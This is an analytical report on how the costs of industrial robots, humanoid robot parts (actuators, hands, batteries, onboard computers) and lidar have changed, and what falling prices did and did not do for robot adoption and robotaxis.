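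*Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, while installations in the European Union fell 11%. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Policy very likely helped, but China became the largest market in 2013, before that strategy began. Its car and electronics industries were also expanding, so the contribution of policy is hard to isolate. The IFR also lobbies governments to support robot adoption, so it has an interest in the question.

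Higher wages presumably make a robot more attractive at any price. The IFR expects labour shortages to keep raising demand for robots in China. But sales can still fall in a high-wage country, as in Japan, where installations fell 19% in 2025.

### The arm is a third of the bill

Price may have had a limited effect partly because the statistics cover only the robot itself. Jurkat and colleagues cite an IFR estimate that the robot makes up roughly a third of the whole system's cost, with the rest going to computers, software and peripheral equipment. Depending on the job, a buyer may need a gripper or welding tool, cameras, safety fencing, and engineers to design and program the work cell.

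When the arm accounts for a third of the system's cost, halving its price lowers the total by only a sixth. The 18% fall in average revenue per robot between 2018 and 2024 would have lowered the system's cost by 6%.

Integration costs may also fall more slowly than the cost of the arm. A maker can sell thousands of identical arms, but a cell for packing bottles differs from one for grinding castings, and customised products tend to get cheaper slowly. Müller writes that small and medium-sized companies often fail to adopt robots because they lack skills in areas such as vision and process design. System integrators, the specialist firms that supply those skills, are often the bottleneck. Subsidies help only companies that already see robots as a solution to their problems. The IFR is more optimistic, and its 2026 report finds that easier programming and integration are reducing deployment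 costs, though its price series doesn't measure those costs.

### Why a low price did not save Baxter

The American company Rethink Robotics tried to make robots cheaper to buy and set up. Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, started Rethink in 2008 with Ann Whittaker. In 2012 it launched Baxter, a two-armed robot that could work beside people without a safety cage and that ordinary workers could teach new tasks. According to Asian Robotics Review, CBS called it "a $3-an-hour worker". Baxter cost $22,000, about a third of the average price of an industrial robot in North America that year.

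The savings came largely from the joints. In a conventional robot arm, a motor and a precise gearbox drive each joint rigidly. Baxter had a spring between the gearbox and the joint. The spring softened collisions, and the robot could sense force by measuring how far the spring bent. This design let Rethink use lighter motors and cheaper gearboxes, according to ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*. But the spring also made the arm less precise, and the software needed to compensate was expensive. Rethink couldn't remove the springs without redesigning the whole robot.

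Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters to load and unload its machines. The robots missed their target positions, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting them before the company sold them. Rethink had also misjudged what its customers wanted. Manufacturers seldom rearrange their production lines, so they cared little about how quickly they could retrain a robot. Rethink's closed design made it hard to add other companies' accessories, and one buyer of Sawyer, Baxter's one-armed successor, had to commission a gripper from a local machine shop.

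Rethink's Danish rival, Universal Robots, charged about twice as much and sold far more robots. Its arms started at close to $50,000, compared with about $26,000 for Rethink's Sawyer with accessories. Like Rethink's robots, they were safe to work beside, but they were also precise and accepted third-party tools. By September 2015 Rethink had sold just over 1,000 robots, many of them to universities, where its Baxter robot was popular for research and teaching. Universal Robots had sold more than 8,000 by the end of that year, according to *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (Crowe, 2018). One distributor sold no Rethink robots in its first 12 months, then started carrying Universal Robots' arms and sold one in the first week.

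Rethink had raised $149.5 million, but it closed in October 2018 when a planned sale fell through. Much of this account comes from former distributors, some of whom had switched to selling its rival's robots, but one of Rethink's investors also blames the springs. The $3-an-hour figure was meaningless for a factory where the robot couldn't do the job reliably.

### ARK Invest's forecast

The investment manager ARK Invest published a Wright's law forecast for industrial robots in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017; updated January 2019), which gives a learning rate of about 50%. ARK predicted that a robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025 and that annual sales would rise from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million. ARK could profit from optimism about the technologies it invests in.

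| | ARK's forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Price per robot | under $11,000 | $25,600 (2024) |
| Robots sold or installed in the year | 3.4 million | just over 600,000 (2025) |
| Annual growth in units from 2017 | 31% | 6% |

The price was more than twice what ARK had forecast, and sales were less than a fifth. Even the IFR's forecast for 2029, 806,000 robots, is under a quarter of what ARK expected for 2025. The Boston Consulting Group was nearly right in predicting a price of about $24,000 in 2025, reasoning that material costs would slow the decline. ARK had criticised that prediction and expected 3D printing to reduce the material in a robot by up to 75%.

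Slow sales don't fully explain ARK's error on price. The IFR's figures imply a stock of about 2.4 million robots at the end of 2018, and factories installed roughly 2.9 million more over the next six years. Cumulative production therefore about doubled, or slightly less if the starting total includes robots already scrapped. At a 50% learning rate, the average price should have fallen to about $14,000 to $17,000. The actual decline implies a learning rate of roughly 16 to 20%, close to the average for manufactured goods.

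ARK probably mistook a change in the mix of robots sold for a fall in their cost. It reported that robot prices had dropped by about half in a decade. But in the IFR's figures for 2007 to 2017, the average price fell 44% in China, 13% in North America and 9% in South Korea, and rose in Germany. As China's share of sales grew and more customers chose small robots, the world average could fall much faster than the price of any particular model.

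ARK's sales forecast also required buyers to be very sensitive to price. For a price cut of 50 to 60% to raise sales ninefold, the price elasticity of demand has to be between about 2.4 and 3.2. Such a strong response is unlikely when the arm is a third of the cost of a complete system, because ARK's price cut would make the system only 17 to 20% cheaper if the other costs stayed the same.

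## Which robot parts are getting cheaper, and which are not?

Parts that robots share with cars and phones have become very cheap over the years, but they make up a small share of a humanoid's cost. Actuators and hands account for most of it, and there is no long record of prices for the precision gears, screws and force sensors inside them. In 2026, competition in China halved the cost of robot hands, while batteries and onboard computers became more expensive.

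### What the parts of a humanoid cost

Actuators are the largest item in a humanoid's bill of materials. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published in April 2026, puts them at 40 to 60% of the total. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) gives a forecast for 2030 in which they make up 51% and hands another 19%. The table compares McKinsey's current shares with the bank's forecast:

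| Part | Share in 2026 | Forecast share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | 51% |
| Hands | mostly included under actuators and sensors | 19% |
| Sensors | 10–20% | 4% |
| Computers and control | 10–15% | 10% |
| Battery and power | 5–10% | 4% |
| Frame | 5–10% | not listed separately |
| Other | 10–15% | 12% |

Some of the disagreement is about classification, since a force sensor inside a joint can count as a sensor or as part of the actuator. Estimates also vary with the robot's design. *BOM Costs*, by Humanoid, a company that makes humanoid robots, cites an Interact Analysis estimate that joint actuators account for over 30% of the cost of complex humanoids and over 50% of the cost of simpler ones without dexterous hands. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) reports an estimate of about $55,000 for the parts of the Optimus Gen 2, including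 $21,000 for the legs and related hardware and $9,500 for the hands.

The dollar amounts vary much more than the shares. McKinsey puts the total bill of materials at $30,000 to $150,000, so actuators that make up half of it could cost anywhere from $15,000 to $75,000.

### What makes an actuator expensive

An actuator moves a robot's joint. Its drive circuit feeds current to an electric motor, which spins fast with little turning force, and a gearbox or screw converts that spin into the slower, stronger movement the joint needs. Sensors measure the joint's position and load, and a controller uses the readings to correct the current, often a thousand or more times a second. The typical robot in Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) has 30 actuators. Sixteen are rotary, for joints such as the neck and shoulder, and 14 are linear, which push and pull like a piston, for joints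 such as the knee and ankle.

The motor is usually a frameless torque motor, which is just a rotor and a stator with no housing, shaft or bearings, so the robot maker can build it into the joint to save space and weight. McKinsey sees little risk of a motor shortage, because makers of electric cars and consumer electronics already buy similar motors in huge numbers.

Gears are harder to make cheaply. A strain-wave gear, or harmonic gear, has a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside, inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, pressing the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup by only two teeth, so the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor. The gear is compact and has almost no play, but the cup has to flex millions of times without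 cracking, and the teeth must be made to very tight tolerances. Capacity grows slowly because producers need special tooling and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve a new supplier.

Planetary gears, in which a central gear drives several others around the inside of a toothed ring, are the cheaper alternative to strain-wave gears. They also withstand impacts better, so the Bank of America Institute expects some makers to use them in robot legs. But they tend to have more play, and a single set reduces the motor's speed much less.

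Linear actuators often use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers surround a threaded shaft and convert the motor's rotation into a push or pull. The older ball screw does the same job with small steel balls, but rollers have more contact with the thread, so they carry heavier loads and last longer. Mass-producing roller screws requires high-precision grinding machines, most of which come from a few European and Japanese companies. McKinsey considers the risk of a shortage even greater for roller screws than for strain-wave gears. Few companies make roller screws, and they lack the broad demand from machine tools and automation that supports ball screws.

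Makers rarely publish prices for these parts, but the forecasts imply what a complete actuator would have to cost. At the bottom of McKinsey's range, if half of a $30,000 robot's budget goes to 30 actuators, each costs about $500, or less if that half includes the hands. The Bank of America Institute's forecast for 2030 implies at most about $330 for a linear actuator and $255 for a rotary one, if the number per robot stays the same. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) forecasts that an advanced robot's actuators will cost $4,000 in total by 2035, or $115 to $160 each for the 25 to 35 it assumes. Roland Berger estimates that critical subsystems such as actuators must become 50 to 90% cheaper for commercial deployment.

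The consultancy Bain expects the most specialised parts to get cheaper fastest. *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* (Qian, 2025) reports Bain's forecast that roller screws and six-axis force sensors, which make up about 40% of production costs, will fall in price by 70 to 80%. Bain also expects the cost of the whole robot to fall by 60 to 70% by 2035. For that to happen, the rest of the robot, including the battery and the computer, would have to get roughly 50 to 70% cheaper.

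There is some evidence that actuator parts are getting cheaper. *人形机器人2026年度策略* (周 and 钱, 2026), a Chinese broker's report, finds that the prices of core robot parts fell considerably in 2025, but that their precision and working life still need to improve, so part of the decline may reflect lower quality. The Chinese robot maker Unitree, which develops its own core components, provides better evidence of lower costs. According to *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026), the unit prices of its main products have fallen, yet its gross margin on four-legged robots rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. Its costs must have fallen faster than its prices. Unitree attributes this to better production processes and to cheaper purchasing as volumes grew.

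Robot makers can also design around an expensive part. Some may replace roller screws with ball screws, which are cheaper but don't last as long, or use only rotary actuators. Roland Berger expects a shift to flatter "axial flux" motors and to cycloidal gears, which use a rolling disc instead of a flexing cup, though both need another one to three years to mature. Moving a joint could therefore get cheaper even if roller screws don't.

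### Hands got cheaper, but precision parts held their price

The clearest recent price decline is in dexterous hands. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, July 2026) reported that competition and rapid product cycles were forcing down the cost of hands and other key parts, but that prices for precision parts were holding up. Technical barriers keep some manufacturers from competing in high-precision components, which reduces the pressure on prices. PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026) similarly finds that Chinese hardware makers have a clear advantage in low-end and mid-range products but have yet to break into the high end.

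Robot hand production is growing from a very small base, so the cost of hands could plausibly fall quickly. Gasgoo's *From Prototypes to Production* reports that the Chinese company LinkerBot had passed 1,000 hands a month and planned to deliver 50,000 to 100,000 in 2026. Even the lower target would average more than 4,000 a month.

Robot hands range from 6 to 42 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), compared with 27 in a human hand. According to the Bank of America Institute, a hand with six can perform 60 to 70% of a human hand's functions. Tesla's third-generation hands contain 50 actuators, while the rest of the robot's body has 28. If buyers switch to simpler hands, the average price falls even when no model gets cheaper, as happened with industrial arms.

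Durability matters as much as price. Roland Berger reports that advanced hands last less than a year in volume applications. At the estimated $9,500 a pair for Optimus, replacing the hands every year would cost $47,500 over five years, nearly as much as all the parts of the original robot.

Force sensors show why some precision parts stay expensive. A six-axis sensor measures force along three directions and twisting around each of them. Small differences between sensors affect the readings, so the maker has to calibrate them carefully, and McKinsey finds that little of this work is automated. Car and phone factories use few such sensors, so robot makers can't benefit from another industry's high-volume production. McKinsey finds that touch sensors are even less standardised, and that many of the leading designs come from start-ups and research groups.

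### Batteries are cheap, and robots need few of them

Battery packs have a much better price record. The average price of a lithium-ion pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at BloombergNEF. In BloombergNEF's latest survey, from 1 December 2026, the average rose 5% to $117, from a 2025 price of $111 in the same constant dollars, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The only other annual increase since the survey began came in 2022, when raw material costs rose. Packs still cost 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

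Much of the increase came from demand for stationary storage on power grids, which exceeded expectations, especially in China. The price of storage batteries rose 23%, compared with 2% for packs in electric cars. The increase may be brief, as BloombergNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, its head of battery supply chain research, says in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that such disruptions typically don't change the trajectory over five or ten years. She expects prices to fall more gradually than before because the industry has matured.

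Changes in average battery prices matter little to the cost of a humanoid. Its pack holds roughly two kilowatt-hours, which would cost $234 at the average price, and the 2026 increase added only $12. But McKinsey's cost shares imply that robot makers spend at least $1,500 on the battery module. Most of the difference presumably pays for custom packaging, electronics and small production runs. Kothari reports a similar gap in vehicles. Packs for buses and commercial vehicles cost $207 per kilowatt-hour outside China, about twice the average for electric cars. Larger orders and standard designs could make robot batteries much cheaper even if cell prices don't fall.

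### Memory prices made robot computers more expensive

Many robots run on Nvidia's Jetson, a family of small computers that process camera images and run AI models on board. In July 2026 Nvidia raised its prices by 33 to 101%, as Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* found by comparing the old and new price lists:

| Jetson model | Old price | New price | Increase |
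|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 module | $2,999 | $4,999 | 67% |
| T4000 module | $1,999 | $2,999 | 50% |
| AGX Orin module, 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | 88% |
| AGX Orin module, 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | 100% |
| Orin NX module, 16 GB | $599 | $999 | 67% |
| Orin Nano Super developer kit | $249 | $399 | 60% |

Nvidia gave no reason for the price increases, but observers suspected the cost of memory, and the price list supports them. The T5000, with 128 GB of memory, rose by $2,000, and the T4000, with 64 GB, rose by $1,000, which is about $16 per gigabyte in both cases. The 64 GB Orin rose by $500 more than the 32 GB version, again about $16 for each extra gigabyte. Memory probably doesn't explain everything, since at that rate the 32 GB Orin would have gone up by $500 instead of $900, and the 4 GB Orin Nano rose by more than the 8 GB one.

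Memory has been getting more expensive. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reported in April that some small computer boards had quadrupled in price since 2024, and that Nvidia was retiring several older Jetson modules early because their type of memory had become scarce and expensive. The hardware company Connect Tech reports that memory prices rose 50 to 55% in one quarter of 2026. In October, Nvidia halved the memory in a small workstation to offer a cheaper version, according to Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026).

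Robot computers may still be getting cheaper relative to their performance. In August Nvidia launched an entry-level Jetson with twice the computing power of its predecessor (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2*). But a robot that needs a certain amount of memory to run its AI model gains little from a faster processor. The Bank of America Institute's forecast for 2030 allows at most about $1,700 for a humanoid's entire control system, roughly a third of the current price of the T5000 module alone.

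Robot builders discussed alternatives to the Jetson in the Open Robotics forum thread *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*. One noted that boards with a Chinese Rockchip processor and 8 GB of memory start at about $200. Several still preferred the Jetson because their programs depend on Nvidia's CUDA software and would take a lot of work to rewrite.

### Why the slowest part comes to dominate

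A part gets cheaper as its own cumulative production grows, which may depend little on how many robots are built. The Bank of America Institute forecasts ten million humanoids a year for 2035, which would need about 20 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The world already makes more than 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year, so robots would add at most 2% to annual output and would hardly affect the price. The same is true of cameras, since phone makers already buy billions of them a year.

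Demand from robot makers can do most to lower the cost of parts that hardly anyone else buys, such as roller screws. One million humanoids with 14 linear actuators each would need 14 million screws. If manufacturers had made a million suitable screws so far, that order would double cumulative production almost four times, and at a learning rate of 20% the price would fall by nearly 60%.

A made-up example shows how the mix of parts affects the total cost. Suppose a humanoid's parts cost $40,000 and fall into three groups. Precision parts get 20% cheaper each time the number of robots made doubles, and motors and electronics get 10% cheaper. Mature parts, such as batteries and cameras, get only 2% cheaper, because robots account for little of their production.

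| Doublings of robot production | Precision parts | Motors and electronics | Mature parts | Total | Mature parts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| 5 | $6,550 | $7,090 | $7,230 | $20,870 | 35% |
| 10 | $2,150 | $4,180 | $6,540 | $12,870 | 51% |
| 15 | $700 | $2,470 | $5,910 | $9,080 | 65% |

If the cost fell 13% with each of the fifteen doublings, as it does with the first, it would end at about $4,600, half the correct figure. The mature parts start as the smallest share of the cost and end up as almost two-thirds of it.

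The projected total depends heavily on the cost of precision parts. If that cost fell only 5% per doubling, because grinding machines stayed scarce or few companies learned to make the parts, they would still cost about $12,000 after ten doublings. The total would then be $22,700 instead of $12,870, with precision parts making up more than half. The fact that precision parts stayed expensive in 2026 therefore matters more for forecasts than the halving of hand prices, though one year is too short to establish a learning rate.

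Cheaper robots are also more exposed to price shocks in mature parts. If a shortage raised the price of those parts by 50%, the total cost in the example would rise by 10% at the start but by 25% after ten doublings.

### Magnets, trade barriers and price wars

Rare-earth magnets could delay production even if every other part became cheap. The strongest motors for their size use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* estimates that China controls about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. It gives lower shares for other actuator parts, such as 40% each for precision bearings and position sensors.

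In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several of the heavier rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets stay strong when a motor gets hot. Later that month the Bank of America Institute published the bank's view that neodymium magnets would not become a bottleneck in the near term. But according to McKinsey, Elon Musk has said that limited magnet supply affected production of Optimus. A cost curve can't predict this kind of problem. A robot maker without magnets can't build motors at any price, and the delay also slows the production that would make other parts cheaper.

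Tariffs and other trade rules can cancel years of cost reductions. The average price of a battery pack in North America rose 16% in 2026 to $145 per kilowatt-hour, mainly because of tariffs and the cost of local production. The average in China was $88. Chinese policies also raised costs. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) reports that the government cut the tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will abolish it in January 2027. The government also introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries in September 2026, which will rise to 4% a year later.

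The effect on specialised robot parts could be larger. Roland Berger finds that export controls and American rules on technology supply chains make critical components two to three times as expensive, and that 13 of these components face a ban on Chinese suppliers. *Humanoid Buy #2*, an investment newsletter (Trader Joe, 2026), quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that a humanoid's parts cost about $46,000 in 2025 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. At a learning rate of 20%, a threefold price increase cancels the savings from about five doublings of cumulative production. Cost forecasts that assume Chinese parts, such as the Bank of America Institute's, may therefore be far too low for a manufacturer that can't buy them.

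Price wars can also make a decline look more permanent than it is. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributed that year's 8% fall partly to excess factory capacity and intense competition, which outweighed rising metal prices. Demand then caught up. Xiao's *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the two companies were leading a round of price increases. Robot hand prices could also rise again if some makers are selling below cost to win orders.

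## Did cheap lidar bring driverless cars?

In the mid-2010s a single lidar could cost more than the car it was mounted on, and several companies expected driverless cars to be common within about five years. Lidar prices have since fallen by more than 99%, yet driverless taxis still operate only in certain cities. Software, safety testing and regulation delayed them far more than lidar prices did. Cheap lidar spread quickly, but mostly in human-driven cars and robot lawn mowers.

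### From $75,000 to $200

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a lidar pulse that returns after 1,330 nanoseconds has hit something 200 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement in different directions, up to millions of times a second, to build a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings.

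Google's early self-driving cars used Velodyne's HDL-64E, a spinning 64-laser sensor that cost about $75,000. In January 2017 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, announced that Waymo had cut the cost of such a sensor by more than 90%, to under $7,500, by designing its own.

Chinese manufacturers charged much less. Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports lidar revenue of RMB 978 million from 729,673 units in the third quarter of 2026, or about RMB 1,340 ($200) each. RoboSense (2026) shipped 330,300 lidars in the first quarter and had total revenue of RMB 459 million, so its average lidar price was at most RMB 1,390.

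Robotaxi operators have not had a 99% price cut, because most of these cheap lidars cover only the area ahead of an ordinary car, while Velodyne's unit covered every direction. China Insights Consultancy's *Industry Report on Global LiDAR Industry* (2025), part of Hesai's stock market listing documents, gives a lidar price range of $200 to $8,000. The report lists high cost as a drawback of spinning lidars, which many robotaxis use, so their operators probably paid nearer the top of the range.

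### From spinning assemblies to chips

A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers and detectors that a motor turns through 360 degrees. Each laser-detector pair is a channel, and more channels give a sharper picture. In older designs, workers assembled hundreds of separate components and calibrated them by hand, so every extra channel added parts and labour.

Manufacturers first reduced the number of moving parts. In the "hybrid solid-state" lidars now common in cars, the lasers and detectors stay still and a moving mirror sweeps the beams across the scene. Some short-range lidars have no moving parts and scan by switching on different lasers in turn.

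They also moved the electronics onto chips. Hesai's *2025 Annual Report* describes chips that combine lasers, detectors, and control and signal-processing circuits, so hundreds of channels fit on a few circuit boards. The cost of the laser-and-detector circuit for one channel fell by more than 95% between 2016 and 2023. Hesai later used the same approach in a spinning lidar for robotaxis, which has 66% fewer components than its predecessor and takes nearly 95% less time in the main production steps.

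As lidar parts moved onto chips, lidar began to benefit from the falling cost of semiconductors, which have some of the highest learning rates on record. Gearboxes and roller screws can't be moved onto a chip, so lidar is a poor guide to how fast a robot's mechanical parts will get cheaper.

### What the learning rate was

RoboSense separately reports its sales of lidars for driver assistance, systems that help to steer and brake while a human remains responsible. The table combines figures from RoboSense's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Unit cost here is revenue minus gross profit, divided by the number of lidars sold.

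| Year | Lidars sold | Average price (RMB) | Unit cost (RMB) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36,900 | 4,350 | 8,740 | −101% |
| 2023 | 243,000 | 3,200 | 3,390 | −6% |
| 2024 | 519,800 | 2,570 | 2,220 | 13% |
| 2025 | 609,000 | 1,820 | 1,470 | 19% |

Counting from the start of 2022, cumulative sales rose from 36,900 to about 1.41 million, or 5.25 doublings. Unit cost fell 83%, which gives

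learning rate = 1 − (1,470 / 8,740)^(1/5.25) ≈ 29%

The same calculation with prices gives only 15%. In 2022, RoboSense was selling each lidar for half of what it cost to make, so it could turn a loss into a profit by lowering its costs much faster than its prices. Selling below cost is the first stage of the Boston Consulting Group's pricing cycle.

The 29% figure is rough because it comes from four years of one company's data, and the count leaves out earlier sales and everything its competitors made. A chip shortage also inflated costs in 2022, though starting from 2023 gives a similar rate of 30%.

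Changes in the product matter more. The rate was 24% per doubling between 2023 and 2024 and 40% in the following year, when RoboSense sold more of its cheaper MX and EM models. Part of that drop came from selling different sensors. The cheaper models aren't necessarily worse, since one of the EM models has more than 500 channels, while RoboSense considers 128 about the limit for mass-producing the older designs. Cost adjusted for performance might have fallen even faster.

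Hesai's figures show how much the mix of products can affect the result. Its total cost of sales per lidar fell from about RMB 9,080 in 2022 to RMB 1,090 in 2025, or roughly 37% per doubling of its cumulative shipments. But according to EqualOcean's *Hesai Group to Report Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2022 Financial Results*, 23% of the lidars Hesai shipped in 2022 were for uses other than driver assistance, such as robotaxis, where sensors tend to cost more. By 2025 that share was 15%, and many of those lidars went into cheaper machines.

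Unit cost also excludes research. RoboSense spent RMB 647 million on research and development in 2025, or about RMB 710 for every lidar it sold, and some of that money paid for the chips that made production cheaper.

Lidar prices fell because lidar became much cheaper to make, not because margins shrank. Hesai's gross margin was 30% in late 2022, when it was starting to mass-produce lidars for driver assistance, but it was back to about 42% in 2025. Manufacturing costs probably fell by 25 to 35% with each doubling of cumulative production, compared with an average of 18% for manufactured goods. The switch to chips can happen only once, so future declines may be slower.

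### The robotaxi forecasts

Ford, the ride-hailing company Lyft, Tesla, General Motors and Waymo all made ambitious forecasts between 2016 and 2018:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a driverless car in high-volume ride-hailing service in 2021 | Argo AI, its self-driving partner, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016: most of its rides in autonomous cars within five years | Human drivers still provided nearly all rides in 2021 |
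| Tesla, 2016: a car drives itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | It stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi company, in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million rides a day, by about 2022 | Just over half a million rides a week in November 2026 |

Ford saw the cost of lidar as an obstacle. When it announced its 2021 target, it also announced an investment in Velodyne to help mass-produce a more affordable sensor. Lidar did become affordable, but Ford did not bring a robotaxi to market.

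Waymo's history is the clearest evidence against the theory. It had achieved most of the cost reduction that mattered to a robotaxi by early 2017, but it did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix. According to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, or a little over 70,000 a day. That is about 7% of the daily number it had suggested for 2022. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week for its Apollo Go service in China in late 2025.

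Robotaxi companies were the lidar customers who cared least about price. Hesai wrote in its 2023 share prospectus that cost tended to be "a secondary consideration" for autonomous fleets, after performance and quality. Hesai is well placed to know, since it had 62% of the robotaxi lidar market in 2025, according to the research firm Yole.

As a rough calculation, suppose a robotaxi gives 20 rides a day for five years, or 36,500 rides, and carries four long-range lidars. At $75,000 each, the lidars add about $8 to the cost of every ride, which would be a serious handicap. At $7,500 they add 82 cents, and at $200 about 2 cents. The price cut to $7,500 may have been necessary for a profitable service, but it was complete before any such service existed. The later cut to $200 could save only about 80 cents a ride.

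### What delayed robotaxis

Tesla's experience suggests that software was a bigger obstacle than lidar. Tesla chose to rely on cameras, so if the price of lidar had been the main problem, it should have been years ahead of companies that used lidar. In 2016 it declared that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves, but it did not start a robotaxi service until June 2025, in Austin, and at first an employee rode in each car.

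Better sensors don't remove the need to interpret a scene. Fortune reports that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Lidar can measure a patrol car's position to within centimetres, but the software still has to work out that the officer wants everyone to stop.

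Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time, because serious crashes are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If r is the rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal accident is e^(−rn). For that chance to be only 5% at the human rate,

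n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Even one death would increase the required distance, and a major software update could make the earlier miles less relevant. Cheaper lidar hardly helps, because equipping 100 test cars with one $75,000 sensor each costs only $7.5 million, while General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

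Waymo had driven just over 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, a decade after that calculation. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Fortune reports Waymo's own finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A humanoid that works unsupervised around people will need similar evidence of safety, and cheaper actuators won't do much to speed up collecting it.

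Regulators can stop a service no matter how cheap its cars are. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise then halted its driverless operations nationwide. After the freeway ban in 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, although it reported no collisions or injuries. Its cars kept running on city streets.

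Driverless cars still need workers. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, including staff who helped cars remotely when they got stuck. Robotaxis also need cleaning, charging and repairs. At Cruise's staffing level, labour costs would have exceeded any further savings on lidar.

Hardware cost matters more once the service works and the operator wants a large fleet. Fitting one $75,000 lidar to each of Waymo's planned 20,000 Jaguars would have cost $1.5 billion, compared with $150 million at the 2017 price. Cheap sensors have probably helped robotaxi companies expand, though they did little to get the first cars running without a driver.

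### Where cheap lidar did spread

Lower lidar prices do seem to have mattered a great deal in driver assistance. Hesai and RoboSense together sold about 99,000 lidars for these systems in 2022 and almost 2 million in 2025. Hesai says carmakers are especially strict about cost, and it now supplies lidar for models that sell for less than RMB 100,000 (about $14,300). A lidar at Hesai's latest average price adds just over 1% to the price of such a car. In 2022, RoboSense's production cost per lidar would alone have added almost 9%.

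Price explains only part of the twentyfold increase, because mass production had only just begun in 2022 and Chinese carmakers were competing to offer better driver assistance. If price were the only cause, the increase would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 3.4, based on RoboSense's prices, which is even higher than ARK Invest's failed forecast for industrial arms required.

Most cars with driver assistance still do not have lidar. China Insights Consultancy expected 67 million of these cars to be sold in 2025, so at most 3% of them could have had lidars from Hesai and RoboSense. Cameras and radars cost no more than $150 each. A camera can also read signs and lane markings, but software has to infer distance from the image, which is harder in poor light. Lidar measures distance directly, even in the dark, but rain and fog create false points that software must filter out.

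It is still unclear whether driverless cars need lidar or can rely on cameras instead. Waymo gives far more driverless rides than Tesla, but it started years earlier, so its lead doesn't prove that lidar is essential. Falling lidar prices weaken the case for leaving it out. Robot makers face similar choices, and a forecast may be too pessimistic if it treats an expensive part as essential when a cheaper part and better software can do the same job.

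Robots are now a large market for lidar. RoboSense's sales for robotics and other uses outside driver assistance rose from 24,400 units in 2024 to 303,000 in 2025, as the average price fell from RMB 8,100 to RMB 2,300. Much of the increase came from makers of robot lawn mowers, who bought new, cheaper models. Hesai has orders for more than 10 million lawn mower lidars.

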